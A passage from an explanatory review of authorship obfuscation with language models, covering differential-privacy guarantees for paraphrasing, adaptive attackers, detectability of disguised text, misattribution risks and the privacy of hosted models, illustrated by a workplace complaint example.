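Another model might restore a style that the first one removed. Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, had models disguise speeches, online answers and essays, then another model imitate the original author from the disguised text. They report that disguise usually had the stronger effect, but repeated imitation gradually restored part of the original style. Giving the models details about the author, such as a name or field of study, generally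 made the disguise less effective.

This is less of a threat to anonymity than it may seem. An imitator that knows the author's name can draw on what it has learned about that person, but an attacker who has the name doesn't need to identify the author. An imitator working only from the disguised text cannot recover clues that were removed, because the same data-processing inequality applies to it as to any rewriter. Nguyen and colleagues also measured style partly by vocabulary overlap, on which disguised texts scored 0.10 to 0.12 and imitations 0.11 to 0.13. Differences this small are weak evidence about whether an attacker could identify anyone.

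### What differential privacy guarantees

None of these systems can promise a limit on what an attacker will learn. Differential privacy can. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any possible output y,

P(M(x) = y) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) = y)

A reader who sees the output therefore cannot tell with much confidence which input produced it. The parameter ε limits how far the output can shift the attacker's odds between two inputs, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. A common variant adds a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.

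Suppose that any two texts count as neighbours, and that the depot manager thinks each of the 40 people on the rota is equally likely (2.5%) to have written the complaint. If ε is 1, the released text can raise the probability the manager assigns to any one person to at most 6.5%. The limit is 79% if ε is 5, and 99.8% if ε is 10. The bound holds for every attacker, including one who knows exactly how the procedure works. It covers the text's content as well as its style, but not what the manager already knew.

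DP-Prompt, which Utpala, Hooker and Chen published in 2023, applies this idea to paraphrasing. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. DP-Prompt can clip the scores to a range of fixed width d, and it divides them by the temperature, T, before the model picks a token. A higher temperature makes the choice more random.

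Replacing the original document with a different one can change each clipped score by at most d. That changes a token's weight by a factor of at most e^(d/T), and the total weight of all the tokens by at most the same factor. The probability of picking any token can therefore change by a factor of at most e^(2d/T). For a paraphrase of n tokens these factors multiply, so

ε = 2nd / T

For a complaint of 100 tokens and a range of 10, a temperature of 1 gives readable text, but ε is 2,000 and the guarantee is worthless. Lowering ε to 10 would require a temperature of 200. The best next word would then be only about 5% more likely than the worst, and the paraphrase would be close to a random list of words. Strong settings damage the text because hiding which document went in also means hiding what it was about.

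Researchers often use DP-Prompt without the guarantee. Li and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 1 without clipping, and they note that its inventors also left clipping out of their main comparisons. Without clipping, d is not fixed, so ε is unknown. DP-Prompt still protected the students from LUAR better than SEAMS did, but it was working as an ordinary paraphraser with some randomness.

DP-Prompt's guarantee covers one document, not everything a person writes. If someone releases 16 posts, each with an ε of 1, the total ε can reach 16, which allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of e¹⁶, or about nine million. Covering a whole account would mean treating any two complete posting histories as neighbours, which would need far more noise.

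AAST and SEAMS also use random noise, but neither guarantees that its output is private. AAST's formal claim covers only an optional random choice between summaries, and Ma and colleagues state that it does not extend to the summary or the finished text. Li and colleagues make no formal claim for SEAMS, and removing the noise made no measurable difference to its results.

### Attackers trained on rewritten text

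A defence that works against a fixed attacker may fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the rewriting and adjusts to it. In a very small test by Fisher and colleagues, on 27 essays by three people, adaptive attackers removed most of JAMDEC's already small protection. JAMDEC had reduced the voting classifiers' correct answers by about three. The reduction was only about one for an attacker trained on both original and rewritten essays, and zero for an attacker trained only on rewritten essays.

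These attackers were trained on the combined output of all the obfuscation systems in the comparison. An employer might therefore be able to train an attacker on the output of several likely tools without knowing which one a worker had used.

Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that the problem is larger with many posts. They tested RUPTA, which uses a language model to anonymise each text separately. Given eight rewritten Reddit posts, LUAR placed the right account among its top eight for 94% or 99% of accounts, depending on the model RUPTA used. Malik and Awan had found that LUAR's accuracy levelled off at about 50% as it combined more rewritten posts, but they compared rewritten posts with originals. In the RUPTA test, both sets of posts had gone through the same system, as would happen if an employer ran a worker's old emails through the tool the worker used. The tests also differ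 in other ways, and RUPTA stays fairly close to the original wording.

But an attacker can adapt only to differences that remain after rewriting, so a defence that makes writers alike should hold up better than one that moves each writer's style by a similar amount. AAST's results fit this, since its lower figures also come from comparing rewritten bundles with each other. Ma and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work, and nobody in these studies retrained LUAR on rewritten text.

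### When the disguise itself is visible

Obfuscated text may be recognisable as obfuscated. In *A Girl Has a Name* (2020), Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan detected the output of older obfuscation programs with an F1 score of 0.87. Those programs often swapped single words for poor synonyms, which makes a text harder for a language model to predict. Fisher and colleagues measured this difficulty as perplexity, which averaged 8.3 for essays by three authors and about 30 after one such program had replaced words in them.

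Newer systems do not leave this trace. JAMDEC's versions of the same essays averaged 7.3, making them slightly more predictable than the originals. But unusually predictable prose can be a sign of machine writing, and Claude Fable 5.2 usually recognised machine writing in the tests by Desai and colleagues.

Many people now have a model polish their emails and reviews, so a machine-written complaint does not show that its author was trying to disguise their style. Signs of machine writing matter more in a small group where few people would use such a tool. An attacker who notices them also knows to compare the complaint with rewritten samples instead of originals.

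### When the disguise points to someone else

When an attacker must choose an author from a list of candidates, disguising one person's writing can cause another to be wrongly named. Altakrori and colleagues raised this objection in *A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution in Authorship Obfuscation Techniques* (2022) and proposed measuring the harm with information theory.

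The harm depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a tool always prevents the manager from naming the right worker. If the wrong answers fall evenly on the other 39 people, the uncertainty is 5.3 bits and nobody attracts much suspicion. If they all fall on one colleague whose writing resembles the tool's output, the uncertainty is zero and that colleague may lose their job. An evaluation that counts only how often the attacker misses the true author would give the tool a perfect score in both cases.

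AAST deliberately moves an account's posts towards the eight most similar bundles of posts by other people. Ma and colleagues warn that an attacker may then blame those people, especially where the surrounding group is small or sensitive. They recommend checking whether false attributions are concentrated on particular people, but they did not measure this themselves.

SEAMS aims for the style of a large group, which should spread suspicion more widely than imitating one person. Models can already imitate some familiar Reddit users. Even with a group style, suspicion can fall more heavily on members who write more like the group's average. The risk of blaming the wrong person is at least as much a reason to distrust attribution as to object to disguise, because a manager who treats the top name on a list as proof can accuse the wrong person even when nobody has disguised their writing.

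### Who sees the draft

A writer who pastes a sensitive draft into a hosted model gives the original text to the company that runs the model, often through an account in their own name. The rewrite may hide the writer's identity from a manager while the company keeps a copy of both versions. Fisher and colleagues chose GPT2-XL partly to avoid this, since it can run on the user's own computer.

Running a model privately can still take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model for SEAMS on a machine with five professional graphics cards, and each university post took about 22 seconds. They also sent the posts to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to make the templates, with their ethics board's permission. JAMDEC's model is small, but the system generates so many candidates that it took about 18 times as long as AAST.

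For a single complaint, a small model and a simple request may be enough. In tests by Shokri and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a good home computer, hid the 25 authors from recognisers better on average than GPT-4 did. The researchers did not check how well either model preserved meaning, and they suspect that Llama may have changed more of it.
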